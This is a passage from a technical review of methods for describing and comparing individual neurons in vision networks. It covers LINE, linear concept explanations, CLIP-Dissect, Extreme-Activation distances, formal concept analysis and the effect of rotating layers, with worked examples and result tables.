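| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is clearly a better description than anything on the first list. But three of the ten rounds repeated concepts from that list, and most of the others were variations on gym equipment. The search never returned to pool tables, although they had the second-highest score, so the neuron may well respond to something that "weightlifting" leaves out.

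The result also depends on which images the generator produces. For neuron 64 of DINOv3, a vision transformer, "hen" scored 1.48 and "feather boa" 1.36. Both have feathers, but images generated from "feathers" scored only 0.26. Perhaps the neuron responds strongly only to a mass of feathers, and the generator produced images of single ones.

### LINE's results

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 neurons from each of six late layers. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare a neuron's top images with a list of 20,000 common English words. INVERT selects the class or broader category that best separates high activations from low ones. DnD uses one model to caption crops of the top images and another to summarise the captions.

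Their main measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a generated picture of the described concept excites the neuron more than a random photograph does. They also calculated the correlation, over a whole dataset, between the neuron's activation on each photograph and how well the description fits that photograph, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
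|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best concept on the first list | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE has the highest average on both measures, although a bug affected DnD's results on the two transformers. LINE and the AUC test use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. With a different generator for the search, LINE's AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the other methods.

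More than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from the first list. The language model supplied the winning description for only 25% of neurons on average, and the other 75% kept an ImageNet class name. LINE was designed to go beyond class names, but it still usually produces one, at least in late layers of networks trained mostly on ImageNet or similar photographs.

The gap between an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.047 shows that a high AUC is easy to get. Every picture generated from "dog" or "whippet" excites the perfect dog detector more than images from the 88% of ImageNet classes that aren't dogs, so both descriptions get an AUC of 0.88. But the correlation with the true labels is 1 for "dog" and only 0.09 for "whippet".

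LINE is also biased toward narrow descriptions because it selects the concept with the highest mean activation. Joining its three best concepts into one description raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, which suggests that one concept is often not enough to describe a neuron.

### A weighted sum of concepts

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron as a sum of concepts, each with a weight, and fits the weights to the neuron's activations for all images. The predicted activation for image $x$ is

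$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image, taken from human labels or estimated by SigLIP. For the neuron mentioned earlier that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, the description might be 4 × snow + 1.5 × dog. The predicted activation is then 4 for an empty snowy field, 1.5 for a dog on a sofa and 5.5 for a dog in the snow.

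To find the weights, the method first runs a regression that sets most of them to zero. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when the next one improves the correlation with the neuron's activation by less than 0.02. Descriptions contain an average of four or five concepts for neurons in the last block of ResNet50 and about two for those in the last block of ViT-B-16.

A weighted sum of concepts can also misdescribe a neuron. The neuron for "grass around animals" doesn't respond to grass alone, but a sum of "grass" and "animal" with positive weights predicts some response to any grass. The sum could describe this neuron only if "grass around animals" were itself on the list of concepts.

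The argument for covering all activations is based on an experiment with ResNet50. The researchers set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's loss and accuracy on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then added up the sizes of the effects, starting with the photographs that excited the neuron most. The table shows the share of a neuron's total effect that occurs on its top photographs.

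| Photographs included | First convolutional layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 5,000 | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 100 photographs are 0.2% of the set. In the last block, a neuron's effect on them is about ten times its effect on an average photograph, so they are a reasonable place to start. In the first layer, the effect is only 1.6 times as large, so there is little reason to single them out. These shares probably make low activations look somewhat more important than they are, because they include thousands of tiny effects even if none changes the network's answer.

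Linear explanations predict activations better than earlier methods. In ResNet50's last block, the correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. Using SigLIP models both to fit and to evaluate the descriptions raised the score, but the method still led with 0.30 when a CLIP model was used for evaluation. Logical formulas did little better than single concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 for formulas with three concepts and 0.15 for those with fifteen.

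A harder test replaces the neuron's output with the value predicted from its description and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the best of these descriptions captures only a small part of what a neuron contributes to the network.

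### Testing descriptions on new images

A description can fit the images used to produce it but fail on others. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) tested descriptions on photographs from the web. They studied 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. They then used concept induction, in which a program searches a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for a description that fits the first group and not the second.

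Next, they retrieved up to 100 Google images for each description. They confirmed a description if at least 80% of the images in a test portion activated its neuron, and 32 of the 64 descriptions passed. On the remaining images, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether each of these 32 neurons responded more strongly to images of its own concept than to images of other concepts. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level for 29 of them.

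These criteria are lenient, because "activated" apparently means any response above zero. The paper's definition of the comparison rate is unclear, but its figures fit this reading, since a neuron's median response to images of other concepts is above zero exactly when more than half of those images count as activating it. The "crosswalk" neuron responded to 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others. The "fence" neuron responded to 99% of fence images, but also to 78% of the others. It passed both tests, although its activity is weak evidence that a picture contains a fence.

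Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a much stricter threshold. Their activation rate is the share of generated pictures that excite a neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both descriptions came from the neuron's top images.

Their method first sets aside neurons without a clear preference, then groups each remaining neuron's top 20 images by similarity and describes each group separately. Finally, it discards descriptions with a below-average activation rate. In ResNet50, the remaining descriptions had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Discarding the weakest descriptions raises the mean, so the 73% measured without that step is a fairer comparison, although it still excludes the neurons set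 aside at the start.

Top images can also mislead because some things often appear together. If a neuron responds to cartons and many of the cartons in the probe set have cats in them, a method may label it "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each top image with a contrastive example, a very similar image that excites the neuron less than average. For the carton neuron, this could be a cat without a carton.

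They use CLIP to turn each image into a vector of length 1 and then subtract what the two images share:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

Here $\phi^+$ is the vector of the top image, $\phi^-$ is the vector of the contrastive example, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. The description is the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches the results of this subtraction, summed over all pairs with more weight for stronger activations. For one unit, other methods produced "spider" or "garden spider", while this one produced "spider web", and spider webs excited the unit much more strongly.

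In ResNet50, generated pictures of the chosen concept produced on average 34% of a neuron's highest activation, compared with 31% for both CLIP-Dissect and linear explanations. Linear explanations still had the highest correlation over all activations, at 0.28 compared with 0.24, averaged over two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. The method can also subtract too much. For an elephant unit, the contrastive examples were other animals in similar surroundings, and subtracting them removed so much of the animal that the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. Halving $\gamma$ restored "African elephant".

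All these checks except the one with Google images rely on a model to draw the concept or recognise it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked people to mark which photographs showed a described concept, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activation over its whole range. Labelling every photograph would have cost about $600 per description.

Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a ladybird, a single rater would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in each photograph. They also showed raters mainly the photographs that affect the correlation most, and corrected for this selection afterwards. Together, these steps reduced the cost to $0.72 per description.

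Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods on 200 neurons, half from ResNet50 and half from ViT-B-16. Linear explanations, limited to one concept each, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. INVERT, DnD and MAIA (a language-model agent that designs its own experiments) all scored about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus on the highest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

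### Descriptions of early and late layers

Most of these evaluations cover only late layers, but Zhou and colleagues tested each layer of an AlexNet. They showed raters a neuron's top image patches with a phrase and asked whether the phrase fitted most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection's labels |
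|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

The approval rates cover only neurons with a valid human description. For these neurons, the first layer's low score of 37% reflects weak automatic labels, since raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions. The method's difficulty with common colours may partly explain this, because 36 of these 57 first-layer neurons respond to colour.

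Linear explanations also do worse in early layers. In ResNet50, the average correlation was 0.23 in the first block, 0.22 in the second, 0.27 in the third and 0.38 in the last. The version limited to ImageNet classes and their broader categories averaged only 0.10 in the first two blocks and 0.29 in the last. A larger vocabulary seems to help most in early layers, although the two versions also differ in how they estimate whether a concept is present. Both use whole photographs, which is a disadvantage for early neurons because they respond to small patches.

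LINE's average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer tested, including the earliest, even though its search starts from class names. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the repeated proposals, but a high AUC doesn't show that a description covers everything an early neuron responds to.

### What text loses for comparison

Anyone who correlates two class-count vectors gets the same number, because the vectors have the same columns in the same order, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. For neuron 1703 of ResNet50, LINE's description was "terrapin", INVERT's was "turtle" and CLIP-Dissect's was "python", each with an AUC of 0.99. If these descriptions belonged to three different neurons, a reader would probably conclude that two of the neurons were similar and the third was different.

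Neurons with identical text descriptions can also behave differently. Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed the label "snowy mountain" for six neurons, but between 41% and 68% of images of other concepts also activated them, depending on the neuron.

A language model can turn two descriptions into vectors and measure the distance between them, but the result depends on the model and on the wording. In the evaluation of MILAN, compositional explanations had a BERTScore of 0.01 to 0.03 against human descriptions, far below Network Dissection's single words. They probably scored low because they are written as logical formulas, unlike the human descriptions. They extend Network Dissection's method, so they are unlikely to have been that much less accurate.

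Some of these methods produce numbers that are easier to compare than their final text. Network Dissection scores every neuron against every concept in Broden. Linear explanations weight concepts from a shared list, but two similar neurons may look unrelated if one gets a weight for "dog" and the other for "pet". One can avoid this by using each description to predict activations for the same photographs and correlating the predictions, but the comparison is only as good as the descriptions' fit to the neurons.

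LINE's first step comes closest to producing a class-count vector. It averages a neuron's responses over all 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 classes, which gives every neuron a list with the same columns. LINE uses this list only to choose the first five names for its scoreboard.

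## Comparing pairs of neurons within one network

Sadeghi scored the neurons of VGG16 individually, then used the same class counts to measure how similar the neurons within each layer are. The results show a clear trend with depth, but it doesn't mean quite what the paper suggests. Later methods compare neurons by their responses, by the images themselves or as sets, which avoids some of the weaknesses of class counts.

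### Correlation and distance in VGG16

For each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, Sadeghi compared every row of the class-count matrix with every other row. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs, and a layer of 512 has 130,816. Pearson correlation served as the measure of similarity and Euclidean distance as the measure of dissimilarity:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_c (a_c - b_c)^2}$$

In the earlier example with three classes, neuron A had the counts 6, 3 and 1, neuron B had 5, 4 and 1, and neuron C had 1, 2 and 7. The distance is 1.4 between A and B and 7.9 between A and C.

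The average correlation between pairs of neurons in a layer fell from the early layers to the late ones, and the average distance rose. Sadeghi explains that neurons in lower layers detect simple features, while those in higher layers detect shapes and are therefore more specialised and less correlated. Sadeghi also interprets high similarity as a sign that neurons respond to many classes, and low similarity as a sign that they respond to particular concepts.

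The paper has no random baseline, but the two measures can be calculated for some idealised pairs. The values below are calculated this way and are not Sadeghi's results. They assume 1,000 equally common classes, and the values for random draws are averages.

| The two lists of 100 top images | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All ladybirds; all ladybirds | 1.00 | 0 |
| All ladybirds; all airliners | −0.001 | 141 |
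| Five images from each of 20 classes; the same from 20 other classes | −0.02 | 32 |
| Random draws from two separate sets of 200 classes | −0.07 | 17 |
| Random draws from the same 200 classes | 0.29 | 14 |
| Random draws from all 1,000 classes | 0.00 | 14 |

The ladybird and airliner neurons are ten times as far apart as two neurons with random lists, yet both pairs have a correlation of about zero. The reason becomes clear when the distance is written in terms of the correlation $r$:

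$$d^2 = V_a + V_b - 2r\sqrt{V_a V_b}, \qquad V_a = \sum_c (a_c - \bar a)^2$$

$V_a$ measures how concentrated a neuron's list is. It is 9,990 for a list with a single class and about 100 for a random list. If the correlation is close to zero, so is the last term, and the distance depends almost entirely on how concentrated the two lists are. The mean distance in a layer will therefore rise as its neurons become more specialised, even if their preferences overlap no less. Sadeghi had already found that neurons in late layers have more concentrated lists, so the rise in distance mostly repeats that finding.

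The correlation adds information about whether two neurons respond to the same classes, but it doesn't measure how many classes each responds to. In the two rows with 200 classes, all the neurons are equally multi-faceted, with a degree of about 0.58, but only the pair that draws on the same classes has a positive correlation. High correlations in early layers therefore suggest that the neurons' top images come from the same classes, possibly because photographs with strong contrast or vivid colours excite many early filters at once, whatever pattern each filter responds to. If so, the correlations partly reflect which ImageNet classes contain such photographs.

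### What a comparison assumes

For a comparison of two class-count vectors to be meaningful, several conditions have to hold:

- Both vectors come from the same probe set, or from probe sets with the same class proportions.
- Both use the same rule for reducing an activation map to one number, and the same number of top images.
- The responses are on comparable scales, or the method removes the scale. Class counts remove it, because every full list adds up to 100.
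- The labels can express the difference between the two neurons.
- Single neurons are meaningful units, and not an arbitrary choice of directions in the layer.
- Each neuron responds to one feature or a few related ones, so a single vector can describe it.
- The similarity is higher than chance would produce.

Sadeghi's comparisons within VGG16 meet the first three conditions, since all the neurons have the same probe set and list length. These conditions matter more when someone compares results from different papers. Suppose neuron F responds most to ladybirds, then strawberries, then airliners. Neuron G responds most to ladybirds, then airliners, then strawberries. Neuron H responds most to strawberries, then ladybirds, then airliners. The table gives their counts in the order ladybird, strawberry, airliner.

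| Probe set | Top images kept | F | G | H | Correlation of F and G | Correlation of F and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each class | 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 ladybirds, 6 strawberries, 10 airliners | 10 | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 0, 6 | 4, 6, 0 | −0.93 | 1.00 |
| 4 ladybirds, 6 strawberries, 10 airliners | 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

With the first probe set, F is identical to G and unlike H. The second has too few ladybirds to fill the list, so the class that excites each neuron second most decides the result, and the order reverses. Keeping only four images restores the original order. The order changes even though the neurons stay the same, and this can also happen with ImageNet's validation photographs, which include only 50 per class.

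A probe set can also lack what a neuron responds to. Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron in CLIP that responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images, so the ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most are misleading. Its preference only became clear from a synthetic image optimised to excite it as much as possible.

Even when the images are suitable, text labels may not preserve the similarities between them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) applies the captioning method DnD to 500 random pairs of neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50. The similarity of a pair's top ten images correlated at only 0.44 with the similarity of its two labels. Labels therefore give a rough idea of which neurons are similar, but they can't replace a comparison of the images.

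If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single similarity score averages over them. *NeurFlow* (2025) avoids this by dividing the images that excite each neuron into groups with similar content, then clustering these groups instead of whole neurons. A neuron can then resemble one neuron because both respond to wheels and another because both respond to fur.

Chance is the condition researchers most often leave untested. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a way to test for it, although in a language model trained on computer code. To find which neurons respond to a construct such as a "for" loop, Wilam generates prompts that contain the construct and draws everything else in them at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. Wilam expresses each neuron's response in units of that neuron's usual spread, then repeats the measurement with newly drawn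 prompts and uses the distance between the two results as the unit of noise. As a further check, Wilam shuffles the prompt labels and requires the real result to exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

Wilam also varied the proportions of different kinds of prompt, which changed the results by a median of 2.34 noise units, more than twice as much as the choice of particular prompts did.

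One could do the same with class counts by building two vectors for each neuron from separate probe sets. The correlation between them would be the highest similarity one could expect between that neuron and any other. For a neuron that responds equally to 200 classes, this ceiling is only about 0.29, the value in the earlier table, so a correlation with another neuron could look weak and still be as high as one could reasonably expect. Shuffling the labels would give the lower limit. Two random lists have an average correlation of zero, but among the 130,816 pairs in a layer of 512 neurons, the highest would reach almost 0.2 by chance.

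### Neurons in different layers

Sadeghi's averages can be used to compare layers, but they don't include comparisons between neurons from different layers. The 4,224 convolutional neurons in VGG16 form about 8.9 million pairs, and only 0.9 million of these are within the same layer. We therefore can't tell from these results whether an early neuron has a counterpart in a late layer, or whether a late neuron combines the preferences of several earlier ones.

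The formulas would work for such pairs, but the result can be misleading because an early neuron receives only a small patch of each labelled photograph. Suppose the top images of the earlier pale-blue neuron are 40 photographs of airliners and one from each of 60 other classes. A late neuron that responds to aeroplanes has 90 airliners and one image from each of ten classes not among those 60. Their correlation is 0.98, although one responds to the sky and the other to the aeroplane.

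Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compare neurons across layers by the content of the images that excite them. They take a neuron's top images, usually 30, and crop each one to the part that contributed to the neuron's response. They use a separate pretrained model, such as CLIP, to convert each crop into a vector, and average these vectors. The similarity of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their average vectors. The crops for the sky and aeroplane neurons would show different things, so this method should give a lower similarity than class counts do.

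More than 200 online participants rated neurons' top images for similarity, for clarity and for whether they showed several distinct things. The computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with these ratings. This is good evidence that the measures capture what people see in the images, but it doesn't show that two similar neurons have the same function. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may treat them very differently.

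They also have a better way of summarising a layer than the average over all pairs. For each of $m$ neurons, they find the most similar other neuron and then average these highest similarities:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k} s(k,j)$$

They call this redundancy. For example, a layer of 512 neurons could form 64 groups of eight, where all eight neurons in a group respond only to the same class. The mean correlation over all pairs is only 0.013, which suggests that the neurons have nothing in common. But with correlation as the similarity $s$, the redundancy is 1, because every neuron has seven exact counterparts. The late layers of VGG16 could therefore contain a lot of duplication despite their low average correlation.

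Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger and wider networks trained on ImageNet, such as ResNet101. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, increased redundancy in a VGG13. This makes sense because a network that regularly loses some neurons benefits from having spares. A penalty on overall activity reduced redundancy.

### Responses to each other's top images

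Bykov and colleagues compare neurons without labels or a second model. Their Extreme-Activation distance is based on how strongly each neuron responds to the images that most excite the other.

They first standardise each neuron's responses over the probe set, so that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. As in their work on the husky neuron, they take a neuron's top images from separate blocks of the probe set. They then calculate four averages for a pair of neurons $i$ and $j$. Writing $\mu^i_j$ for the mean response of neuron $j$ to the top images of neuron $i$, they arrange these averages into two vectors:

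$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix}\mu^i_i\\ \mu^i_j\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix}\mu^j_i\\ \mu^j_j\end{pmatrix}$$

The first vector contains both neurons' responses to $i$'s top images, and the second contains their responses to $j$'s. The distance depends on the angle between the two:

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

Suppose a husky neuron has a mean response of 4 to its own top images and 3 to those of a malamute neuron, while the malamute neuron has a mean response of 3 to the husky neuron's top images and 4 to its own. The vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. If neither neuron responds to the other's images, the vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular, and the distance is 0.71. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 only when the vectors point in opposite directions.

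Standardising matters because a neuron with a large scale would otherwise dominate the distance. For example, two neurons that respond weakly to each other's images might have vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4), with a distance of 0.51. If the second neuron's values were ten times as large, the vectors would be (4, 10) and (1, 40). The distance would fall to 0.18, and the neurons would look similar.

Bykov and colleagues also use a layer-wise version, in which each vector contains the mean responses of all the neurons in the layer to one neuron's top images. Two neurons are then close if their top images have similar effects on the whole layer. Another version replaces the photographs with synthetic images. It doesn't need a dataset, but without one it can't standardise the responses. In Bykov and colleagues' experiments, this version usually gave about the same angles as photographs did.

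One advantage over a correlation is that a person can look at the images behind a small distance. For example, the output neurons for "zebra" and "lionfish" in ResNet18 respond to each other's top images, which show black and white stripes on both animals. The output neurons for "broom" and "safe" are also close, but the images that excite both share only a watermark.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It ignores moderate and negative responses, and it averages over a neuron's top images even if they show unrelated things.

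### Testing the Extreme-Activation distance

Bykov and colleagues checked whether their distance agrees with human judgement by comparing the distances between output neurons, whose classes are known, with distances between the class names. They didn't ask people to compare the neurons. They measured the distance between names in four ways, three using WordNet and one using Word2Vec, which places words used in similar contexts close together. They tested eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

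In a second test, they trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. They used five outlier-detection methods to find the ten digit neurons from the distances alone. The last column of the table gives the average AUC, which is 1 if every digit neuron ranks as more unusual than every photograph neuron, and 0.5 on average if the ranking is random.

| Distance | Correlation with word distances, ImageNet | Correlation with word distances, CIFAR-100 | AUC for finding digit neurons |
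|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation over all images | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Spearman rank correlation over all images | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Extreme-Activation, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The layer-wise version agreed best with the word distances in all 16 networks. Bykov and colleagues chose its settings on one of these networks, the ImageNet ResNet18, using the same word distances, but this can't explain its lead in the other 15. The pairwise version was only slightly better than Pearson correlation, so much of the gain comes from using the whole layer's responses.

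However, agreement with word distances is a questionable goal. Zebras and lionfish are far apart in WordNet, so a measure would score lower for detecting their shared stripes. The test also covers only output neurons, so it provides little evidence about hidden neurons whose features have no class name.

The digit test is more direct, but white digits on a black background look very different from photographs, and the results depended heavily on the outlier-detection method. The AUC for the layer-wise version ranged from 0.67 to 1.00.

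Bykov and colleagues used synthetic images to calculate layer-wise distances between the 512 neurons in ResNet18's last hidden layer, and looked for neurons unusually far from the others. The synthetic images for one outlier, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the neuron responded to them, they added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs and compared its responses with and without the characters. Its responses separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters.

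Bykov and colleagues found similar neurons in two other networks. In DenseNet121, neuron 427 responded to Latin text with an AUC of 0.84, and the AUC was still 0.81 after the whole network was trained further on chest X-rays. This matters because hospitals sometimes mark X-rays with text unrelated to the patient's illness. A class count would probably have missed the watermark neurons, since ImageNet has no class for watermarks. ResNet18 mostly classified the synthetic images for neuron 154 and its neighbours as things like "carton", "swab" and "broom".

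An outlier neuron is not necessarily undesirable. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to respond to rare but natural things. Searching for outliers can also miss a widespread problem, since no single watermark neuron is unusual if many neurons respond to watermarks.

### Neurons as sets

Another approach ignores how strongly a neuron responds and treats it as the set of images that activate it. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two such sets with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared images divided by the number of images in at least one set:

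$$d_J = 1 - \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

If two neurons each respond to 100 images and share 50 of them, the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. Unlike a correlation of class counts, this distance distinguishes two neurons that respond to different photographs of the same classes. But it doesn't show whether one neuron's images are a subset of the other's. If a whippet neuron responds to all whippets and a dog neuron responds to all 120 equally common breeds, the distance is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, even though every image that activates the whippet neuron also activates the dog neuron.

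Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics for tables of yes-or-no properties, describes such relationships. A formal concept is a group of objects together with all the properties they share, provided that no other object has all of those properties. The concepts form a lattice, a diagram in which smaller groups sit below the larger groups that contain them. *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) applied the method to recordings from a high-level visual area of the brain to explore how the neurons' responses relate different images to each other.

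For example, suppose a neuron is linked to a class if at least three of its top ten images belong to that class. In the earlier example, neurons A and B are both linked to ladybirds and strawberries, and neuron C is linked to airliners. A and B therefore form a concept together with those two classes. If the threshold is four images instead, A is linked only to ladybirds, while B is still linked to both classes. A's classes are now a subset of B's, so the two neurons, which looked identical at a threshold of three, form a hierarchy.

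In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) build two tables for the neurons in the last hidden layer. One records which images activate each neuron above a threshold, and the other records which classes each neuron is linked to by a large enough weight. Unlike a class count, the second table describes a neuron's effect on the class scores.

To find out how much information the thresholds remove, Hirth and Hanika assigned each of 100,000 ImageNet images to the class whose weights were closest to the image's activations. They then checked how often this class matched the network's prediction.

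| Network | Activation function | Agreement with original values | Agreement after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 94.5% | 55.2% |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 94.4% | 75.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 98.5% | 95.7% |

Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU that allows small negative values. Hirth and Hanika attribute the poor results for ReLU networks to the lack of negative values, which makes it hard to define when a neuron is inactive. They recommend using Tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1, and setting the threshold to zero.

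Their own experiments on photographs of fruit suggest that this is only part of the reason. Small networks with Tanh reached 94% to 98% agreement after thresholding, and ReLU networks reached 80% to 90%. Networks with no activation function reached only 56% to 82%, although their values were split almost evenly around zero. Tanh probably does well because it separates positive and negative values more clearly, leaving fewer near the threshold.

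Thresholds also removed some differences between classes. In one fruit network a type of cherry became indistinguishable from a plum, and in another two kinds of apple became identical. The lattices are also so large that a person can inspect only a small part of one. With 16 neurons, they contained between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts, even when Hirth and Hanika counted only active neurons. With 32 neurons, they contained at least 150,000.

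A hierarchy in the lattice need not correspond to a hierarchy of meanings. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane, where no cluster was a subcategory of another. The region that the autoencoder's units assigned to an inner cluster covered 92% to 95% of the next cluster outwards, while the region assigned to that outer cluster covered 70% to 73% of the inner one. The inner clusters looked like broader categories only because of their position.

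Groups can also be nested when the units that match them are not. Zhang and colleagues examined autoencoder units in a language model, using word fragments grouped by their first letters. Every fragment that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so the "st" group is nested within the "s" group by definition. For each group, they found the unit with the smallest set of fragments that covered at least 70% of the group. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8% had units whose sets were nested in the same way.

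## Matching neurons between separately trained networks

Comparing two neurons only makes sense if single neurons are meaningful units. One way to test this is to train the same network twice from different random starting weights. If a ladybird neuron is a natural part of recognising insects, the second network should have one too, probably at a different position in the layer. We have no reason to expect a counterpart if the first network could just as well have spread its ladybird signal over fifty neurons. Researchers also rotate layers, replacing every neuron with a random mix of all the neurons in its layer. If single neurons are special, these mixes should match the other network less well than the original neurons do.

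### What a rotation changes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU:

$$f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $W_1x$ is the list of first-layer responses to image $x$. Suppose we rotate this list by multiplying it by a rotation matrix $O$. The second layer can undo the rotation with the inverse matrix:

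$$W_2 O^{-1}\, O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Every image gets the same scores as before, but every first-layer neuron now responds to a different pattern. In a linear network, the pattern each neuron responds to is therefore arbitrary.

A ReLU between the layers changes this. If one neuron has a high weighted sum for ladybirds and another has one for airliners, a 45-degree rotation replaces the two sums with their total and their difference, each divided by √2.

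| Photograph | Original sums | Rotated | Rotated, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | 3, 0 | 2.1, −2.1 | 2.1, 0 |
| Airliner | 0, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1 |
| Ladybird on an airliner window | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, 0 |

The first and third photographs now produce the same output, so their outputs are also the same in every later layer. If the rotation comes after the ReLU instead, the next layer's weights can undo it, as in the linear network.

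When a rotation would destroy something in this way, researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, add a geometric argument. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the only rotations that keep every non-negative list of outputs non-negative are those that only reorder the neurons. This makes the axes special within one network, but a second network could still learn different ones.

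"Privileged" can mean that an axis recurs in independently trained networks, or that it lines up with something people have a name for. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separate these two meanings in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. A neuron might have either property without the other.

### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to test the second meaning, after earlier work had found that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixes of neurons. They took the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and counted how many different concepts had at least one matching neuron. A random rotation lowered the count by 80%, and partial rotations lowered it by less. The count also fell in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and in one trained on a larger set of places,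 each tested with ten random rotations.

The rotation made the layer much harder to describe in words but barely reduced the network's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the responses after the ReLU and retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after retraining with unrotated responses.

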